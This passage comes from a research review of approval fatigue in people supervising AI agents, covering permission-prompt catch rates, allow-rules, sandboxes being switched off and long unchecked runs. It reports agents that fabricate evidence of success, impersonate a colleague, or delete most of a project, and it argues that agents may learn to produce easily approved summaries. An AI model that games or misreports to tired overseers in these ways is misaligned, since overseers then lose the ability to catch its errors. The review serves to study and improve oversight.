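The low-prevalence effect is hard to reduce. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people slow down and having two people search together. Only one helped people detect rare targets. It gave them short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they learned whether they had answered correctly, but it also increased false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, but how often a target appeared still influenced them more than its reward did.

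A detector that selects what people see should help, because it raises the share of real targets. In the example above, one in 1,000 actions is harmful, compared with one in 57 alerts. But that is still far rarer than the one in ten at which people in the laboratory did badly. Reaching even one in ten would require cutting the detector's false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.8%.

### What happens when hospitals remove alerts

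If too many alerts cause the problem, removing the useless ones should improve the response to the rest. One pre-post study that Ancker and colleagues cite supports this, though the effect was small. After a children's hospital removed irrelevant drug-interaction alerts, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. The rate would have fallen somewhat even if pharmacists had paid no more attention to the remaining alerts, because the removed alerts were ones they were right to override.

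Outcomes for patients are more informative. Between September 2018 and September 2019, nine intensive care units in the Netherlands switched in random order to software that warned only about high-risk drug combinations. Among 9,887 patients, staff gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations after the switch (plausible range 5% to 18%), after adjustment for differences between units and patients. But four of the nine units had not used interaction alerts before, so the 12% combines the benefit of removing bad alerts with the benefit of introducing good ones.

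*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025) found no such improvement. A hospital removed two types of non-critical alert, about 13,000 alerts a month, and prescribing did not change significantly. In the accompanying survey, 81% of physicians said the volume of alerts overwhelmed them, and 55% admitted to dismissing alerts without reading them. If physicians were already ignoring the 13,000, that would explain why removing them changed little. The removal saved physicians some clicks with no evident downside, but there is no sign that they gave the remaining alerts more attention.

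Filters can remove far more alerts than this. *Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home* (2026) reports that filtering alerts by how severe a deviation was and how long it lasted reduced the median number from 74 to 5 per patient per day. The number of alerts alone doesn't show whether nurses or doctors responded better to the remaining alerts.

### Browser warnings that people heed

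People don't always ignore warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, used Firefox and Chrome data to observe how users responded to more than 25 million security warnings. Each warning filled the page, and users could either leave or click through to the site.

| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
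| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users heeded each type of browser warning except Chrome's SSL warning, which appears when the browser can't verify a website's identity. Malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct, but SSL warnings often appeared only because somebody had set up the site badly. This is what we would expect if people learn which warnings to believe.

Chrome users clicked through SSL warnings twice as often as Firefox users, a gap that accuracy can't fully explain. By default, Firefox remembered a user's choice to proceed to a site, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times. The same behaviour means clicking through one warning out of two in Firefox and nine out of ten in Chrome. Chrome also blocked access to some important sites when their certificates failed.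 Users might have heeded warnings on those sites, so the blocking could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. Firefox's warning was also more alarming, with a picture of a policeman.

Requiring extra clicks to bypass a warning seems to have done little to stop people from bypassing it. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed them more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, when they see the warning, and then click as many times as necessary.

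Chrome users showed signs of fatigue. The most common SSL error made up 56% of Chrome's SSL warnings, and users clicked through it 81.8% of the time, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates made up 17.6% of the warnings, and users clicked through those 57.4% of the time and took longer to do so. Habituation could explain the difference, but so could experience with particular sites, since a site with the common error usually shows it on every visit, while an expired certificate is unexpected.

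These results show that people can take warnings seriously, but under much easier conditions than supervising an agent. Chrome installations that showed any SSL warnings averaged fewer than four in about five weeks. An agent that asks for approval before every command can make more requests than that in a minute.

### From alerts to approval requests

An approval request holds up an agent's work until the user answers it, so a user who has stopped paying attention but wants the task finished will approve it. Browser warnings are a closer comparison than control-room alarms, which operators can leave unanswered, because a browser warning also blocks what the person is trying to do.

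Fatigue is also harder to detect with approval requests than with alarms. The Energy Institute suggests counting the alarms that operators fail to acknowledge in each shift as an early sign of trouble. With approval requests, this count stays near zero however tired the user is, because every request in a finished task has an answer. The approval rate can't replace this count, because a rate of 97%, as for single actions in Claude Code, could mean that users approve without looking or that nearly all the actions are fine.

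Blocking a decision doesn't necessarily change it. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (2015) describes a hospital where doctors could override certain alerts only after contacting a pharmacist for a password that changed daily. They still overrode 65.3% of them. The pharmacist explained the danger each time, so the doctors at least knew the risk, which an "approve" button alone does not ensure.

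A failing plant keeps producing alarms, but a single blocked agent sends no further requests until it gets an answer. A person can still be overloaded when supervising several agents. If each agent works for two minutes between requests, and each request takes 30 seconds to judge, one person can keep up with at most five agents. With more, requests pile up, and the person must either let agents wait or judge faster.

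Remembering earlier answers should reduce repeated requests, as it did in Firefox, but it is riskier for an agent. Firefox stored an exception for one certificate on one website. A user might tell an agent not to ask again about a delete command after approving its use on a temporary file, and the agent could then use the same command to delete forty branches.

Learned expectations may be a bigger problem for approval requests than for alerts. An alert means that a detector found something suspicious, while an approval request may only mean that a rule requires permission for that type of action, so an even larger share of requests can be false alarms. The rarity of real targets should also worsen the low-prevalence effect, although most experiments on it used images, and reading a command is a different task.

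Requests that all look alike also make habituation more likely, because the part that matters is often a few words in a familiar box. Changing the appearance might keep users paying attention for longer, but Vance and colleagues tested this in the field with about five warnings a day, not hundreds.

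## Approval fatigue in people who supervise AI agents

In manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approve 93% of these requests, and in August it reported 97%. People quote these numbers more than any others as evidence of approval fatigue, but by themselves they don't show that anyone has stopped paying attention.

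### What an approval rate can show

If 97% of requests are for acceptable actions, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them. Someone who refuses three requests in every hundred at random also approves 97%. Each reviewer in this table answers 1,000 requests and refuses 30:

| Reviewer | Harmful requests | Harmful ones refused | Acceptable ones refused | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 30 | 30 | 0 | 100% |
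| Misses most problems | 100 | 30 | 0 | 30% |
| Refuses at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 3% |

We would need to know what share of requests should be rejected to distinguish careful reviewers from those who approve by reflex. Anthropic doesn't give this figure for real requests, but says that most are probably for safe, routine commands. It still takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, partly because users reject plans far more often.

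The rise in approvals from 93% to 97%, which means refusals fell by more than half, is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, but newer models may also have proposed fewer bad commands. The people still answering prompts in August may also have been a different group, because from March anyone who disliked the prompts could switch to the automated reviewer.

### One dangerous command per session

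To measure a catch rate, researchers need to know which requests are harmful, and the simplest way is to plant one. Anthropic planted one dangerous command in each session of its experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about the permission prompts. Approving the command did no harm, because the experiment changed only the text of the prompt.

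Besides the catch rates of 13.6% for the testers and 89% for the automated reviewer, Anthropic reports how far the two overlapped. The automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it allowed. The rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
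| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both the automated reviewer and the human testers would have helped very little. As Willison points out, the reviewer still lets 11% through. The testers stopped only 6 of those 116 commands (5%), compared with 15% of the ones the reviewer blocked. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, the testers would have stopped about 16.

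Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This is fairly direct evidence of approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people. Someone who clicks quickly gets through more prompts and may have been more likely to see the dangerous command late. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the command's position or how many testers saw it after the fiftieth prompt.

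### Why testers missed most commands from the start

Fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the misses. If all 1,053 testers had stopped commands at the early rate of 17%, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143. They would still have missed 874, or 96% of the number they actually missed.

One possible explanation is that the testers had nothing to lose, because damage to a test environment didn't matter. Some may even have noticed the command and approved it anyway, since refusing might have delayed the task. In that case, 13.6% understates how often people notice danger.

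But people can do much better in a simulation with no real stakes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant took 18 actions, of which 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those 7, and refused only about 6% of the actions that the task required. They also distinguished between actions, with 30 letting the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight and only 7 letting it post publicly that the user was travelling.

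Several differences could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient, the data or the amount of money. Yan's participants should have refused more than a third of the actions, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a session, and people tend to miss rare targets. Yan's participants had also just answered questions about which kinds of action they would want an assistant to take without asking, which probably made them more alert.

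Commands are also harder to read than plain descriptions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a request from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user had asked it to replace one word in one file. The request showed a line of shell script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word, and then searched the file for both the old word and the new one. A shorter command can be just as hard to judge. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. Anthropic calls its planted commands clearly dangerous, but a tester in the middle of another task may not see the danger as clearly as a security engineer would.

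The testers may also have arrived with habits from earlier work, where they could have already approved hundreds of harmless prompts. In the experiment by Vance and colleagues, attention to warnings recovered only partly overnight, so the low starting rate could include fatigue built up over weeks. To find out, Anthropic would have had to compare testers who had used such tools before with testers who had not.

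Real users have something to lose, and some of them refuse dangerous actions. Part of Anthropic's set of 52 dangerous actions comes from sessions in which an employee said no. Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automated reviewer in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer.

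That comparison suggests real stakes don't make manual approval reliable, but users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends reviewing actions personally for high-stakes changes to production systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions include the riskiest work and would contain more serious harm even if people reviewed it well. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary one.

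### Reviewers over several months

A single session is too short to show how habits develop. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents in public GitHub projects, mostly over the first seven months of 2025. These people reviewed the agents' work at the end rather than approving single commands. Yu and colleagues split each person's 10 or more reviews into an early and a late half. Overall, approvals rose from 30.1% in the early half to 36.8% in the late half, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. About half of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

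Approvals of the agents' code might also have risen because the code improved. Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly, but they offer several indirect checks. The typical size of a pull request stayed the same, so the later ones were probably not simpler. In a statistical model that included both the date and the number of reviews a person had done, the rise was associated with the number of reviews, not the date. Approvals of code written by people fell in the same projects, from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

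None of these checks rules out the possibility that approvals rose because the agents' work improved. Pull requests can stay the same size and contain fewer bugs. A person's number of reviews rises over time, so the effect of doing more reviews is hard to separate from the effect of agents improving over the same period. Approvals rose only for agents, but this would also happen if agents improved and human contributors did not.

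Yu and colleagues put more weight on the comments, arguing that reviewers who had learned to trust good code would approve more of it but inspect it just as closely. Comments on specific lines fell from an average of 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to comment less. However, better code would also reduce comments, because reviewers would find less to correct. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this is no better as a measure of effort, because it includes the time the code spent in a queue before anyone opened it.

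The study therefore shows that experienced reviewers approve more, but it doesn't show whether they also miss more errors. Testing that would require planting errors, as in Anthropic's experiment, but over months instead of in a single session.

### How people avoid being asked

Users who tire of approval requests can turn some of them off. Claude Code lets users write allow-rules, settings that let certain commands run without a request. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one for shell commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

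Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python or Node. The interpreter rules are nearly as broad as the shell rules, since a Python program can delete files as easily as a shell command can. If both percentages refer to all active users, almost everyone who writes a rule writes one of these two kinds. A user may add a Python rule to stop requests about a harmless test script, but the rule also allows every Python program the agent writes later.

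These settings limit how many harmful actions manual approval can catch. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. If harmful actions were equally common in all sessions, a perfect reviewer in the other three quarters would stop only 75% of them. A reviewer who caught 13.6% of the harmful actions in those sessions would stop about 10% overall, and fewer if allow-rules let some through. The 97% approval rate excludes all actions that ran without a prompt.

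Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from GitHub but also from social media, forums and a vulnerability database. They judged that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without approval, and in 31 the approval request didn't show what the command would do. A few reports involved both.

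Some of these users had turned off a protection for a particular job. One user of the coding tool Cursor disabled its delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Zhong and colleagues also describe how sandboxes, which confine an agent to certain files, block legitimate work such as running tests. Users then get a request to run the command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these requests, they switch the sandbox off.

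The reports show that this kind of loss occurs, but not how much switching off approval requests adds to a user's risk. The 80 cases are 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start without approval prompts. The two figures cover different tools and periods, so the match may be a coincidence. But if a quarter of all sessions ran without approval, a quarter of the damage would come from them even if approval made no difference. The collection also includes 83 weaknesses that had not yet caused any known harm. Failed user review was rarely the only cause, since Zhong and colleagues found failures of the model in 168 reports and of the surrounding software in 218.

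### What developers say about their own attention

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose several answers:

| How respondents handle requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Believe they read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
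| Check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| Look mainly at the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

A third also said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the real share is higher, since people may not notice or admit it. The survey recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, so it may not represent developers in general. The answers also depended on the question, since 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions overall, while 47.7% believed they read requests carefully.

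The interviews show several reasons for approving requests without reading them. One developer found careful reading exhausting. Another had worried about permissions at first, but kept seeing similar requests and "stopped caring". A third described having three hours to deliver something and reading nothing. Only some of this is fatigue, since the developer with the deadline might have read every request on a quieter day. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not take repeated approvals as evidence of what a user wants.

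Many respondents said they saved their attention for requests that looked risky. About three quarters checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% did so for unexpected requests. This is sensible when attention is limited, but it works only if the danger is visible at a glance. In the branch cleanup, the word "delete" would probably prompt a closer look, but a Python script that deleted the same branches might not.

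A larger survey found that many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 developers how often they did this for seven types of action. Overall, 64% said they did so often or very often for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. The share who often approved at least one type without close review was only slightly lower among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) than among the rest (67%).

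Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. Awareness itself probably doesn't make people careless. The question covered worrying practices as well as incidents, so people who approve requests without close review may know of such practices from their own experience. Developers on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review, for six of the seven types of action.

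Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed, were less likely to approve four of the seven types without careful review, including destructive commands. Diffs may give people something concrete to check, or careful people may be more likely to read them. Like the other findings, this one relies on developers' own accounts, and nobody tested which harmful actions they would have caught.

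### When more requests make a system less safe

Asking a person about more actions might seem to be safer, even if it is tedious. But under certain conditions, extra requests let more harm through. The argument runs as follows:

1. A reviewer's catch rate falls as requests accumulate.
2. The extra requests are mostly for acceptable actions. This is likely if the software already asks about the riskiest actions, since whatever it adds is less risky.
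3. Harmful actions reach the same reviewer after the extra requests, before the reviewer's attention has recovered.
4. The reviewer catches less harm through the extra requests than the resulting fatigue lets through later.

The last point depends on the numbers. Let q be the chance that the extra action is harmful and d the catch rate when the reviewer sees it. After it come m more requests, each with a chance p of being harmful, and the extra request lowers the catch rate on each by δ. If all harmful actions do equal damage, the extra request reduces safety when

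q × d < m × p × δ

The testers' catch rate fell by 12 percentage points over roughly 50 prompts, or about 0.24 points per prompt, and was about 11% halfway through the decline. Suppose an agent makes one extra approval request at that point, 30 more requests follow, and 1% of those 30 are for harmful actions. The extra request then lets through 30 × 0.01 × 0.0024 = 0.00072 more harmful actions on average. Since testers catch only about 11% of harmful actions, the extra request would stop as many as it lets through only if the action it asks about had at least a 0.65% chance of being harmful. It would still be worth asking about an action as risky as the later ones, but not about a file listing.

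Evidence that fewer requests lead to better review is thin. In Yan's second group, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went too far. These participants spent about 12 seconds on each request, compared with 8 seconds for those who answered all 18, but blocked slightly fewer of the 7 (53.9%). This shows that a shorter list doesn't automatically make people stricter, but 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone, in which case cutting them to 10 could not reduce fatigue.

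People in a third group first wrote their own rules about which kinds of action to allow, forbid or ask about, and then received about 11 requests each. They approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that answered every request. The study doesn't show why, and the 66.8% excludes actions that their rules allowed or forbade automatically. Approval in this study seems to have depended more on how people came to receive requests than on how many they received.

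Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turned the argument into a simulation. It uses 125 actions that a coding agent might take, chosen to be difficult. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and counted the last two groups, 83 in all, as dangerous. Fixed rules gave the clear cases a risk score, a language model scored the rest, and the software escalated every action whose score reached a threshold. The reviewer's reliability r, which is the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on the load, meaning how many requests the reviewer has answered:

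r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

The reviewer has a capacity of C requests and catches everything up to that number. Each further request lowers reliability by 0.02, down to a minimum of 0.2. With C = 25, reliability is 1 at the 25th request, 0.5 at the 50th and 0.2 at the 65th.

Turan then varied the threshold to find the share of actions to escalate that let the fewest dangerous ones through:

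| Capacity C | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, the difference between 42% and 57% is about 12 of the 83 dangerous actions. When Turan assumed a perfect reviewer and penalized missed dangers far more heavily than false alarms, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to escalate almost everything. The case for asking the reviewer less often therefore depends entirely on the reviewer's decline.

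That decline is an assumption in a simulation that involved no human reviewers. Much of the result follows from the formula alone. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through all 125 requests, the reviewer would miss none in the first 25, about 41% in the next 40, and 80% in the last 60. The overall miss rate would be 52%, close to the simulated 57%. Turan makes the same point and proposes a study with real reviewers to measure the actual decline.

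Turan also measured disagreement about which actions are risky, using three reviewer personas played by a language model, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules. The pragmatic persona called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely, was 0.52, or moderate agreement. This shows that different instructions to a model produce different labels, but it is little evidence of how much people would disagree. If people do disagree this much, a catch rate depends on whose labels the researcher uses, and the simulation uses only Turan's own.

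The simulation differs from ordinary use in two other ways. Two thirds of its actions are dangerous, while most real requests are probably for safe ones. Its reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers started at 17%.

The argument still holds with the testers' lower rates, but the gain is smaller. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, 5 of them harmful, and the reviewer's catch rate falls steadily from 17% to 5% over the first 50 requests and then stays there. A person who reviews all 100 actions catches 0.40 harmful ones on average. If the software requests approval for only the 20 actions it rates riskiest, and those include 4 of the 5 harmful ones, the person catches 0.58. That is almost 50% more with a fifth of the requests, but on average more than four of the five harmful actions still go through. If the 20 requests included only 2 of the harmful actions, the person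 would catch 0.29, and reviewing everything would be safer. Reducing requests therefore helps only if the software is reasonably good at choosing which actions to send for review, and it can't make up for a reviewer who misses most problems even when fresh.

So far, all of this treats harmful actions as accidents, but someone who wants one approved can also exploit a high volume of requests.

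## Too rare: long unchecked runs and supervisors who lose track

Asking a person less often spares their attention, but it also lets the agent work longer between checks. An early mistake can then spread through the later work before anyone sees it, and the person who eventually checks may have become less able to notice or correct it. More reliable agents reduce the first problem, but they may worsen the second by giving people less to do.

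### How errors compound

If each step of a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one wrong step ruins the result, then a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 90% of steps right completes ten steps without error about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and one that gets 99% right completes a hundred without error about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

By the same formula, small gains in reliability allow much longer runs. An agent has an even chance of getting through 69 steps at 99% reliability per step, and 693 steps at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives this relationship by assuming that steps are independent and equally reliable, and that the agent never corrects a mistake.

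In practice, agents do correct mistakes. If an agent errs on 1% of steps and repairs a share r of its errors in time, a hundred steps succeed with probability (1 − 0.01 × (1 − r))¹⁰⁰:

| Share of errors repaired | Chance that 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 17% | 43% |
| 70% | 74% |
| 85% | 86% |

These repair rates come from *LH-Bench* (2026), in which three coding agents turned designs into working web pages. The agents corrected 70.3% of 590 errors. They corrected over 85% when the software returned a specific message, such as a syntax error, but only 17% when it gave an ambiguous signal about configuration. Most of the 590 errors were failed tool calls, which agents can usually see. Misreading "old branches" produces no error message, so the 70% figure is probably too optimistic for such mistakes.

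Repair rates also vary between models and tasks. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 5.5 completed 48 of the 105 planning episodes in which it had made an execution error, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed 16 of 28. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, corrected about 19% of its wrong steps in *ReflectPO* (2026). Outside feedback seems to matter a great deal. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, models that try to correct their own reasoning without such feedback don't reliably improve and sometimes get worse.

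### Where errors enter a run

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,794 runs of coding agents, of which 1,184 failed. In half of the failed runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16. In one run, a command to change folders failed at step 2 without an error message. The agent then built an entire website in the wrong folder and saw its first error message at step 23.

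Decisive errors would tend to come early even if every step were equally risky, because a run can have only one decisive error. If two thirds of runs fail, as they did here, and every run lasts 27 steps (the median for failed runs), a constant risk per step would put half of the decisive errors in the first 10 steps. Half actually came in the first 7, which suggests that early steps are riskier, but only slightly.

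Agents also made errors in successful runs, and in 71% of those runs they recovered from at least one. Successful and failed runs differed more in how agents responded to signs of trouble. Agents acted on at least one such sign in 92% of successful runs, but they did so before it was too late in only 37% of failed ones. After the point from which they never recovered, agents kept working in 82% of failed runs, and in 26% they claimed success based on fabricated evidence. The models date from 2025 and passed between 19% and 45% of the tasks, depending on the model and the software around it. Current agents should therefore fail less often, but they may not notice their remaining mistakes any sooner.

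A person who checks in can often see what the agent has missed. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. One agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply, though anyone who checked in during that time could have ended the wait.

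When a check comes late, the only loss is often time. Zhao and colleagues found that agents typically had just one step after the decisive error in which they could still recover on their own. But a person could have stopped the website run at step 15 and started again in the right folder, losing thirteen steps of work. A check in the middle of a run can also miss the error. A model that read unfinished runs identified only 18% of those already beyond recovery when given just the task's name, and 29% when also given the main requirements.

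### How long agents run unchecked

Most runs are still short. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. These figures predate the current models, so the longest runs are probably longer today.

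People are less involved where tasks are harder. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks given to agents through its public interface for developers, but only 67% on the most complex. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each one is impractical, but an error can also affect more of the steps that follow.

An AI agent may become less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that the failure rate is constant, like the decay rate of a radioactive atom. He used data from METR, an organisation that measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs for it, not by how long the agent runs. Ord withdrew the proposal in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis of the data suggested that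 the rate falls during a task.

These data can't establish that either. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure per hour and the other half 50%. If the tasks last one hour, 30% fail. Extending them from one hour to two turns 24% of the successes into failures, and extending them from two to three does the same to 19% of the remaining successes. The hourly risk seems to fall, but only because the riskier tasks tend to fail first. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the usual plots of success rate against task length are compatible with a falling, constant or rising failure rate within each task. In four experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps also made the models less accurate on the same first steps, largely because the longer tasks came with longer lists to work through. A good first hour is therefore a weak reason to skip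 the next check, and reliability on short tasks may overstate reliability on long ones.

### Three ways a supervisor loses track

Researchers distinguish three kinds of decline in people who supervise automation:

| | What declines | How quickly | What restores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Attention to rare signals | Within about half an hour | A break |
| Loss of situation awareness | Knowledge of what the system is doing and will do next | During a run | Catching up, or taking part in decisions |
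| Loss of skill | The ability to do or judge the work | Probably over months | Practice |

In the branch cleanup, a user with a vigilance problem watches the forty names appear without taking them in. A user who has lost situation awareness reads the names but doesn't realise the agent has moved on to the remote copies. A user who has lost skill knows the branches are remote but has forgotten that deleting them can destroy unmerged work.

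The psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated the vigilance decrement in 1948, after wartime radar operators had missed submarines during long watches. In his clock test, people spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial, one equal step per second. Occasionally it jumped twice as far, and they had to press a key. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not show this decline. Unlike alert fatigue, which comes from a stream of unnecessary alerts, the vigilance decrement can result from a long wait in which very little happens.

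Losing concentration is unlikely to be a problem during a typical 45-second turn. It could matter in a 45-minute run, but only if someone watches all of it, and many people don't. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me*, and one described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. People supervising agents may look away altogether more often than they lose concentration while watching.

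In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. Participants made decisions in a simulated car-navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules. The five levels of automation ranged from none to full. At the levels in between, the person chose, approved or could veto the system's decision. Then the expert system failed, and participants had to decide alone. After full automation, they understood the situation less well and took longer to decide than after working manually. The loss was smaller when they had kept some control.

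Endsley and Kiris attributed most of the loss to people passively receiving decisions instead of actively working them out. If they are right, showing people more of an agent's activity won't help much unless they also have something to decide. An agent leaves a log, so its supervisor can catch up, which a driver often can't do. But reading several hundred steps takes time, and the supervisor has to know that they need to catch up.

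The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the loss of skill in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave people to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Operators then have to handle the difficult failures without the daily practice that would help. The first generation can draw on skills learned from running the plant manually, but later generations never acquire them. Bainbridge based her argument on experience and existing research, not an experiment.

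### Evidence from colonoscopy

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, summarises the best-known recent field study of skill loss with AI, which took place at four Polish endoscopy centres. The centres had begun routinely using software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, but doctors still performed some examinations without it. In the three months before the software arrived, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the software. The drop of 6 percentage points has a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The study covered 1,443 examinations but had no control group, so a change in patients or season could explain part of the drop.

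A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for patients and other factors.

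The two results conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors still allows for a moderate decline, though one as large as the Polish average is unlikely. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more growths with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The Norwegians also went back to unaided work for about a hundred examinations each on average, which could have restored any skill they had lost. The Polish doctors worked without the software only some of the time. The studies suggest that skill loss is possible after a few months but not inevitable.

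### Whether oversight itself degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents and go further, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise agents tire, lose track of the work and get out of practice, and then approve whatever reads well. If developers train new agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, which weakens oversight even more.

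The evidence behind each step comes from different kinds of system:

| Step | Main evidence cited | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|
| People tire of approving | Reports from users and developers | Agents |
| People lose track of the work | Endsley and Kiris; research on developers who supervise coding agents | Older automation and agents |
| People judge work by superficial signs | Studies of fluent answers and citations; the same research on developers | Chat systems and agents |
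| People lose skill | The Polish colonoscopy study; a study of essay writing | Detection software and chat systems |
| Training on careless approvals makes agents worse | Research on flattery by chatbots, but no direct test | Chat systems |

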